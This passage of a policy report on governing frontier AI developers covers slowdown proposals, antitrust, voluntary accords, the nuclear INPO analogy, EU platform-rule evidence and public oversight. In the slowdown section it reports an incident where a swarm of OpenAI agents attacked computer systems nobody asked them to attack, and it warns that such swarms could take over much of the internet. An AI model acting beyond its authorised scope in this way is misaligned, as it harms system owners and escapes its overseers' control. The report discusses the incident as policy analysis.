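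Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, but the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in one copyright settlement, and a tiny fraction of what a catastrophe would cost. A few specialist insurers test AI products before covering them, so there is some market for the safety of applications. Insurers so far lack both the data to set a price for covering the underlying frontier models and the capital to pay the largest claims.

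### The call to slow down together

By mid-2026 some developers were asking for a common rule. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Lawfare* that antitrust law might prevent one. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics asked why the industry needed the government to stop work it could stop itself. One reason, according to the race models, is that a developer that stops alone falls behind and removes only part of the danger.

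On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Damage from that incident was minimal. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

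1. Each developer lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators, whatever its rivals did. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI posted that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. The four biggest developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

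The endorsements required no sacrifice, but a developer that admits evaluators who can publish gives up some secrecy and control. By November Anthropic had evaluators at work. Amodei then proposed legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, along with mandatory risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go well if developers do their jobs.

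Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that froze the ranking would suit the leader. Amodei himself says one benefit of a coordinated slowdown is that developers would gain time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

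A slowdown would not reliably preserve the ranking, though. In early December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American leaders. If they halved their speed and the Chinese developer did not, it would catch up in about six months, unless its progress depends on copying them. Competition from outside the group makes the proposal less attractive as a way to protect profits and harder to carry out. It is also why the third step matters.

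### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally discuss safety, including the pace of development. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Gold (2026) reported that week that some senators had already tried to add an exemption to a defense bill.

The legal problem arises because American law treats an agreement between rivals to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices. Both leave customers with less for their money. Suppose three developers each plan to spend 10 on a better model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other two. If they all agree to wait, each saves 10, none loses customers to the others, and buyers go without the improvement. The developers' combined profit rises by 30 whether they are waiting because the model is dangerous or because competing is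 expensive, so a court can't infer their motive from the profits.

Safety is also a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An industry that believes competition makes its product dangerous has to take that complaint to lawmakers.

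Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduced smog, under the pretense of sharing research. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. In both cases engineers from rival firms had met to discuss technology that protected the public, and the alleged agreement left the public worse off. An agreement on the pace of AI development could also harm the public if developers used it to postpone safety features along with dangerous abilities.

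On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar statements by several executives on one day may not be enough. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict any company's output. Even a weak suit can make lawyers more cautious, because a firm that loses such a case pays three times the damages.

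Administration officials dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt by incumbents to keep challengers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The same report describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

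In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists whether AI companies need a formal antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Most opposed an exemption and favored guidance from the enforcement agencies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. They can register a joint research project, which limits the damages they might owe. They can also agree on how to test a model, since courts usually weigh the benefits of a common standard against its harm to competition.

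These options cover evaluators, shared warnings and common tests fairly well, but they are much less useful for a joint limit on speed, the step that would slow the race. Europe offers even less certainty. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, which rules out the kind of clearance it gave washing machine producers in 1999. A limit imposed by law avoids this problem because rivals who obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

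### What the companies signed

On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). According to Mascellino, the signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) accept four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

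The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves. The companies signed the accord 17 days after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

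The accord's audits could still improve safety if the auditors are strict. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will reproduce the conflict of interest that weakened credit ratings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the president's approval does not make every agreement they reach at those meetings legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that federal officials had known about and approved their price-fixing scheme.

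On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) lists the Call's main promises as outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, because developers whose models have similar faults can learn from each other's failures.

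### The nuclear operators' private inspectorate

American nuclear power companies have policed one another since 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on in a form the Pennsylvania operators could use. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

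INPO sends teams of engineers, some of them from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so the head of a company with a poorly graded plant has to face all the others. The industry's insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

| Arrangement | Outside check | What a member risks by failing |
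|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Resident team that can publish | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Auditor or evaluator | No penalty in the accord |
| Paris Call | Testing "where appropriate" | No penalty in the text |
| INPO | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Shame before peers, higher premiums, the regulator's attention |

Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another meltdown anywhere could close every plant in the country. Operators also have a direct financial interest in each other's safety. After a severe accident at any American reactor, the law requires the owners of all the others to help compensate the victims, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

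AI developers have a weaker interest in one another's safety than American utilities had in 1979, because a rival's accident can bring them customers. Most of the utilities were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor. Suppose four AI developers have 25 million customers each, and an accident drives half of one developer's customers to the other three. Each of the three gains about 4.2 million. The accident hurts them overall only if it also frightens more than about 17 percent of their original customers away from AI. A catastrophe would do that, but a data leak would not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that AI companies founded in 2023, publishes research and lets members exchange warnings, but it doesn't inspect or grade them.

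Even INPO has needed the backing of a regulator. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The following January, with the owner losing money every day the plant stood idle, INPO sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. No American agency has comparable power to halt the training of an AI model, and bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models had not become law by early December 2026.

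## Measured effects of rules imposed on digital platforms

Few binding rules on frontier AI developers are old enough for anyone to have measured their effects. Online platforms have faced binding rules for longer, especially in Europe. Some of these rules require a company to treat people better, and others try to make it easier for competitors to challenge the company. Researchers can study both kinds by comparing websites, countries or advertisements before and after a rule took effect, or with and without it.

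### Fewer trackers, but a larger share for Google

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, often the person's consent, to collect personal data, and lets regulators fine violators up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The law matters to most websites because they load software from outside vendors that measure audiences, sell advertising or track visitors across sites. Visitors seldom know which vendors a site uses, so a site gains little business by dropping them.

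Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. Websites with audiences outside Europe also cut their connections to vendors, though the law did not bind them.

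Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Websites may have first reacted to the threat of fines and then relaxed where enforcement looked unlikely.

The law's protection also depends on whether visitors accept tracking. *RegTrack* (2026) found less advertising and tracking software on websites for EU visitors who had not yet answered the consent request, but the amount rose sharply once they clicked "Accept". In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of manipulation, users who accept tracking also make those who refuse easier to predict, because the platform learns about each user from data on similar people.

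### The missing apps

GDPR may also have reduced the supply of mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law, and finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

Many apps have hardly any users, so a third could disappear without much loss. The fall in new apps matters more if nobody can predict which ones will succeed. If one new app in 1,000 becomes a hit and the number of new apps falls from 10,000 a year to 5,000, users lose five hits a year. Janßen and colleagues use an economic model to estimate the long-run loss at about a third of app use and of consumer surplus. This estimate excludes the value of better privacy, although NBER's *Impacts of the European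 Union’s Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and therefore probably overestimated the exits. For example, if Google had removed low-quality apps at about the same time, the study would have attributed those exits to the law. The law plausibly increased exits, but the figure of a third is best read as an upper estimate.

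### Why a fixed cost favors large firms

Suppose a law requires every firm to spend 1 million a year on lawyers, records and security. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of 1 billion, and 20 percent for a firm with sales of 5 million. If both had a profit margin of 15 percent before the law, the large firm's margin would fall to 14.9 percent, while the small firm would go from a profit of 750,000 to a loss of 250,000.

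Concentration rises if the small firm then closes. In the earlier example of a market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the smallest firm's exit would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 3,000 to about 3,580 if its customers moved to the other three in proportion to those firms' shares.

This can't fully explain what happened to website vendors, because concentration rose within a week, too soon for many vendors to have gone out of business. Websites were choosing which vendors to keep, and a site that could be liable for a vendor's conduct had reason to prefer one with a large legal department. Fewer companies then tracked each visitor, but Google could still track people across much of the web.

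Lawmakers can avoid burdening small firms by exempting them. Two later EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, reserve their heaviest duties for the largest platforms.

### An order to balance housing advertisements

Academic audits showed that Facebook's software skewed who saw job and housing advertisements. Meta, which owns Facebook, had little commercial reason to fix this, because people who never saw an advertisement could not complain about missing it. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements, and they settled within days.

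According to the US Department of Justice's page on the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. That was about half a minute's revenue. The settlement's more important terms required Meta to build a system that reduced the skew, meet numerical targets and submit to an outside reviewer. The department said court oversight of these terms would last until June 2026.

The system compares the people who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it. Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's views of all advertisements, but men get only 40 percent of the views of one housing advertisement. The gap is 10 percent, the share of views that would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. While the advertisement runs, the system keeps measuring the gap and adjusts Meta's automatic bids to win more views from the group that is seeing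 too little of it. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

The targets set how many advertisements must stay within a gap of 10 or 5 percent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the outside reviewer's report for May to August 2024, gives these results for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views.

| Trait | Largest gap allowed | Share of advertisements required to comply | Share that complied |
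|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the larger group of advertisements with at least 300 views. But Meta had proposed Guidehouse and paid for its work, and Guidehouse calculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied. The table also doesn't show how many advertisements would have complied without the system. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Meta's own two-week test of this. In the more successful of two versions, the share of advertisements with a gap above 10 percent fell by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race.

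In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. They bought pairs of identical ads and labeled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. The racial gap was above 10 percent in all 18 tests without the system. With it, the gap was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The gap by sex was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

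### What the order cost, and what it left out

This improvement had drawbacks for both advertisers and viewers. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. In four of six tests with an advertisement for a hair product, both of the groups that Imana and colleagues compared saw less of it, so part of the gain in equality came from showing it to fewer people. Each advertisement ran for a single day on a $20 budget, and none was for housing, so the loss for a large housing campaign could be quite different.

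This loss was avoidable under the settlement. When Imana and colleagues divided an advertisement's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The settlement set a target for balance but none for reach, so Meta could comply with a method that passed the cost on to advertisers.

The settlement also counts views instead of people. An algorithm that showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly fair. Small campaigns have the same weight as large ones. For race, 19 percent of advertisements are allowed to exceed the 10 percent gap. If housing campaigns vary in size as much as political ones on Meta do, the largest 19 percent would account for 79 percent of all views. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta exploited either weakness, but the official targets could not have revealed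 such exploitation.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, without binding targets. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the hair product's audience without the system, 55 to 60 percent when the advertisement carried a job or credit label, and about 44 percent when it carried the housing label. The voluntary version achieved only about a quarter of the change that the court-supervised version did. That fraction is rough because the comparison used one advertisement and three audiences, but it is unusually direct evidence that a company does more to reduce harm to others when a court can check the result.

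### Browser choice screens

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is mainly meant to help competitors. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a three-year review of the law, lists seven gatekeepers with a total of 23 services. Since March 2024, Apple and Google have had to show phone users in the EU a list of browsers to choose from, instead of giving them Safari or Chrome by default.

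*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 others. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113 percent higher on Apple devices and 12 percent higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

The rule was much the same for Apple and Google, but its effect depended heavily on how each company carried it out. Apple showed the screen to both existing and new users, whereas Google showed it mainly on new phones. In one survey, 36 percent of people planned to buy a phone within a year. If only that share of Android users saw the screen, the overall increase of 12 percent implies an increase of about 33 percent among those who did. Samsung phones make up about half of Android use, and if none of them showed the screen, the implied increase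 would be 68 percent.

The rule worked, and the choice screens probably imposed little burden, since each user spends at most a minute on a choice that can last for years, though nobody has measured that burden. The rule did not transform the market. Firefox averaged only about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices across the EU during the study, so even a doubling leaves it tiny beside Safari. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. The researchers could not see whether Firefox's new users came from Safari or from other small browsers.

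Skeptics doubt that choice screens can do much more. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026) argues that people have misread a study of Google's earlier Android screen as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share. After that screen was introduced in Europe, Google's share of searches there fell by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 7 points in Russia and 12 in Turkey, where governments intervened in other ways.

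### The map that users could not click

Another change under the DMA inconvenienced users without helping competitors. The law forbids gatekeepers from favoring their own services in search results. In January 2024, Google complied by making the map in its desktop search results unclickable for EU users and removing the link to Google Maps. It could instead have shown other companies' maps beside its own or let users choose one.

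Pape and Rossi (2026), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, compared EU countries with others over the following year. Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21 percent in the EU, as users had to take an extra step to reach Google Maps. Total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and neither Bing Maps nor other rivals clearly gained.

Removing Google's advantage gave people no new information about other maps, whereas the browser screen showed them the alternatives. Part of the difference may also be that some users know several map services and like Google's best. Other changes under the DMA may have worked better. Pape and Rossi cite a study by Waldfogel in which Amazon's own products lost some of their advantage in its rankings after the EU named the company a gatekeeper.

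### Fines and delayed features

In July 2026 the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search was still ranking Google's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favorably than those of rivals. The Commission fined Google €460 million for this, part of a total of €890 million (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) puts the search fine at 0.13 percent of the turnover of Google's parent company, or about 11 hours of revenue, and the length of the breach at 28 months. The fine therefore came to about €16 million for each month of the breach, which was profitable if favoring its own services earned Google more than that.

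The threat of further penalties is stronger than the $1 billion fine. Google had 60 days to comply or face periodic payments of up to 5 percent of its worldwide revenue, according to Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*. Google, which has an interest in the rule's failure, claimed in response that its earlier changes to search results had significantly reduced travel bookings.

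Apple has blamed the DMA for its decisions to withhold or delay features in the EU. MacRumors (2025) lists iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a computer, as unavailable there and live translation through earphones as delayed. In June 2026 Apple also delayed its new Siri AI in the EU. According to Markeviciute (2026) in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, the Commission answered that nothing in the law prohibits new products and that Apple had asked for an exemption instead of opening its system to rival assistants. Nobody has measured how much users lose from these delays, and a company that wants a law changed has a reason to hold features back.

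Evidence on prices is similarly weak. AppleInsider describes a study, commissioned by Apple, in which app developers in the EU did not pass lower fees on to customers. MacRumors notes that the study left out prices on the web and in rival app stores, where the DMA's effect on prices might have been largest.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals more directly with harm. It bans deceptive design and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. The evidence so far is mostly enforcement decisions and audits, which record what platforms did but not whether users were better off.

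The Commission resolved one early case quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened a case over the app's possible addictive effects and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The intervention caused little disruption because few people yet depended on the feature and TikTok had hardly begun to profit from it.

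Changing a platform's main product is harder. The Commission took nearly two years to reach its first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025. It found that X's paid blue check marks misled users about who had been verified, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers entitled to data. Outsiders need the archive and the data to detect whether a platform favors one side in an election. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications also broke the law. These features are far more valuable to TikTok than the rewards were.

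The DSA also requires a yearly independent audit of each very large platform. Many of the first reports, published in late 2024, listed duties that a platform had failed to meet, so the auditors did not just approve everything. But each platform selects and pays its own auditor, as borrowers do with credit rating agencies. The auditors also mostly check whether a platform has followed the required procedures, and a platform can complete its risk assessments on time while its users continue to lose sleep because of it.

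### Rules that add competitors and rules that set a floor

Choice screens and the ban on favoring one's own services are meant to add competitors or strengthen existing ones. The housing settlement and most of the DSA set a safety floor, a minimum standard that applies whatever customers want. Safety floors have the better record on reducing harm to people who had no part in the sale, though largely because of the housing settlement. An independent test confirmed that the settlement reduced a measured harm of this kind.

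None of the studies of choice screens or maps measured harm to outsiders, so they cannot show that rules promoting competition fail to reduce it. But such rules work through users' choices. A wider choice of browsers may give better privacy to someone who switches from Safari to Firefox, but it does not help someone who never saw a housing advertisement.

GDPR's record is weaker partly because users can waive its protection, and the design of the consent request affects whether they do. The DMA also requires gatekeepers to ask before combining a person's data from different services. The European Commission reports that more than 45 percent of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90 percent in some cases, but it doesn't name the companies or measure what the refusals achieved. Such high refusal rates suggest that many people who click "Accept" elsewhere do so mainly to get past the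 banner, rather than because they want tracking.

Another advantage of the housing order was that the government and Meta could agree on a number to measure the harm. Nobody has an equivalent number for manipulation. Regulators can ban particular features, as they did in effect with TikTok's rewards, but a platform can look for another feature that keeps people watching just as long.

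## Arguments for and against public oversight of AI developers

Platform rules helped outsiders most where a public body could set a target and check the result. Public oversight would apply the same idea to AI developers by giving public bodies legal powers to supervise them. These powers can range from requiring disclosure to licensing developers and regulating price or quality. Supporters argue that the market leaves some harms uncorrected however many firms compete. Critics mostly accept that such harms exist but doubt that governments would reduce them at an acceptable cost.

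### Why the market may need a supervisor

Buyers pay much less for other people's safety than for their own, so a monopolist and a firm with ten rivals will both skip a precaution that mainly protects others. Legal pressure can make firms do more. For example, Meta's voluntary system for balancing job advertisements achieved only about a quarter of the change that its court-supervised system achieved for housing advertisements.

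Developers also find it hard to slow down alone. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, and in Gan's race model one developer's restraint provides about a quarter of the benefit of the same limit on all three developers. The July statement asking for the government's help eventually had more than 1,300 signatures, including some from chief executives, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A limit set by statute would also avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

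Supervision should be easier while there are few firms to supervise. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework in which private assessors would check models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replies that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. Suppose testing each major model takes ten evaluators two months. Testing four such models a year from each of five developers would require about 33 evaluators. Testing the same number from each of the 47 language-model developers that the OECD counted would require more than 300. Either number is small for a government, but few people can do this work and developers pay them very well. The institute warns that requiring models to pass a test before release is effective only if the agency has enough staff to keep up.

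### Tools for a concentrated industry

Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, start from market power instead of safety. They doubt that antitrust suits will be enough, because a suit takes years, deals with one company's conduct at a time, and has become harder to win over the past four decades. They would rather set rules in advance, using tools that governments have long applied to railways, telephones and electricity:

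- Separation of business lines could stop a cloud company from owning a model developer that competes with its own cloud customers.
- Equal access would make a company serve rivals on the same terms as its own divisions, and interoperability rules would make it easier to combine or replace products.
- Utility-style rules would control prices and the quality of service.
- A public option, such as government-owned computing power, would compete with private suppliers.
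- Cooperatives would put a business under the ownership of its users.

Narechania and Sitaraman also expect competition to produce less biased models, because consumers may prefer them. The audits of hiring software give little support for this. The customer is the employer, not the job applicant, and models from different companies share many of the same errors. Their related suggestion that regulators should sometimes target the model rather than the application is better, since one flawed model can affect every product built on it.

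Korinek and Vipra (2023) propose combining open entry with safety standards. Antitrust authorities would keep a dominant developer from extending its power into neighboring markets, and regulators would hold the most capable models to standards for safety, privacy, non-discrimination, reliability and interoperability. Open entry needs such standards because it otherwise rewards newcomers that skip safety tests. If every developer had to run the tests, newcomers could not undercut their rivals by skipping them.

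### Market power that pays for research

Goldstein and Salib think that regulating prices and products could do serious damage even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on work by the Nobel economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which they read as showing that innovation peaks when firms face enough competition to push them and have enough market power to profit from what they invent.

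Suppose an improvement costs 30 to develop. A monopolist whose earnings would rise from 100 to 120 would not develop it. Two close rivals earn 20 each, and the first to improve will earn 90 until the other catches up. A firm with an even chance of being first can expect to gain 35, so it tries. If dozens of rivals could copy the improvement at once, the winner might gain 5, and no firm would try.

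Goldstein and Salib suspect that the AI industry is already near the best level of competition. About four companies at the frontier can earn high profits for a few months before followers offer something similar for much less. Under utility-style regulation, officials would instead either set standards for a protected monopolist or invite bids for a product they had specified. They would have to guess which research will work, and even leading experts disagree about that. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which would fail. They are also skeptical of a public developer, because private investors are already investing heavily in the industry. They advise doing nothing about market power for now, even if it appears.

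Older economic theory strengthens their case against price rules. In Spence's model, a price cap discourages quality, including any safety that buyers value. Averch and Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility will overinvest in equipment if its regulator allows a return above the cost of capital. Such a rule would encourage AI developers to buy more computing power, which would work against efforts to slow the race for it. If a developer could earn 10 percent on capital that costs it 8 percent, each extra $1 billion of chips would add $20 million a year to its profit.

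Goldstein and Salib's argument is much weaker against safety rules, because they weigh prices, quality and innovation but not harm to outsiders, and because a developer required to test for dangerous abilities can still choose what to research. The temporary profit that rewards innovation also rewards arriving first, and in the race models this reward drives developers to cut safety. The level of competition that is best for innovation could therefore be too high for safety.

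Their most optimistic scenario has a similar problem. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue and a 1 percent profit margin. Customers would benefit from prices barely above cost. But a company that saved 2 percent of its revenue by skimping on safety work that customers can't see would triple its profit, and it would have little future profit to lose if they found out.

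### Capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Each developer has billions at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has little, so officials hear mostly from developers. Officials also depend on developers for information, and some hope to work for them later.

One argument against public oversight is that a licensing agency for AI could end up protecting the companies that helped to write its tests. American aviation is the standard example of a regulator protecting established companies. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they charged. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to join the major scheduled airlines, and it granted none.

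Capture can also make rules too weak. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Hashim favors strict rules, so others may view the draft more favorably. Two months later members of Congress were proposing considerably tougher bills, so Anthropic's effort had not yet succeeded.

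Supporters of oversight can reply that self-regulation already gives companies the power they would gain by capturing a regulator. The FAA's oversight of Boeing failed partly because the agency let the company's own employees do much of the checking. A reasonable response is to design the agency to resist capture. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July called for a yearly check on whether auditors remain independent of the industry, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*.

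In a statement on the same bill, carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This popular proposal could make capture worse if developers choose their verifiers, as the results from credit ratings and smog checks suggest. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes helps only with failures that appear quickly.

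### Small developers and open-weight models

Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small firms, and websites' use of outside vendors became more concentrated after GDPR took effect. American lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and had higher tiers for the developers that spend most (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, argued that this would let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape.

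The exemption becomes a bigger problem as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, in line with the earlier estimate for training costs, a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched about five months later by one that takes less than 10²⁶. The newer model would fall outside the law despite having the same dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could lower the limit every year, but that would bring more small developers under the law. They could also regulate by ability instead of size, but then someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law applies.

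Open-weight models make the choice about oversight harder because nobody can recall them. An agency that required the power to withdraw any model would in effect ban open release. That would weaken the fast followers who keep prices down, and researchers would lose models they can inspect freely. The delay between closed and open models partly eases this problem. When an open-weight model is three months behind, regulators can already see how people have used and misused closed models of similar ability, which would give them a better basis for stopping the few releases that look dangerous.

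### What officials do not know

An agency may require the wrong test. If a test costs 10 per model and prevents no harm, requiring it wastes that money and may also convince people the model is safe. Freedman argues for private verifiers because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law can. Even METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models.

But buyers, insurers and courts know even less, and developers don't seem to know enough either. Some rules would reduce this ignorance. The July FRONTIER Act included a public registry and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, which could spread the kind of warning that the operators at Three Mile Island never got. Developers might share more warnings if the law protected them for doing so. A bipartisan bill from July would let them exchange information about security threats, with safeguards against anticompetitive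 conduct (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

Some rules require far more knowledge from officials than others. Officials would have to know a chatbot's costs and how fast its quality is improving to set a fair price for it, but if a model has just broken into a hospital's computers, that fact is all they need to know to stop it.

### The government as a danger

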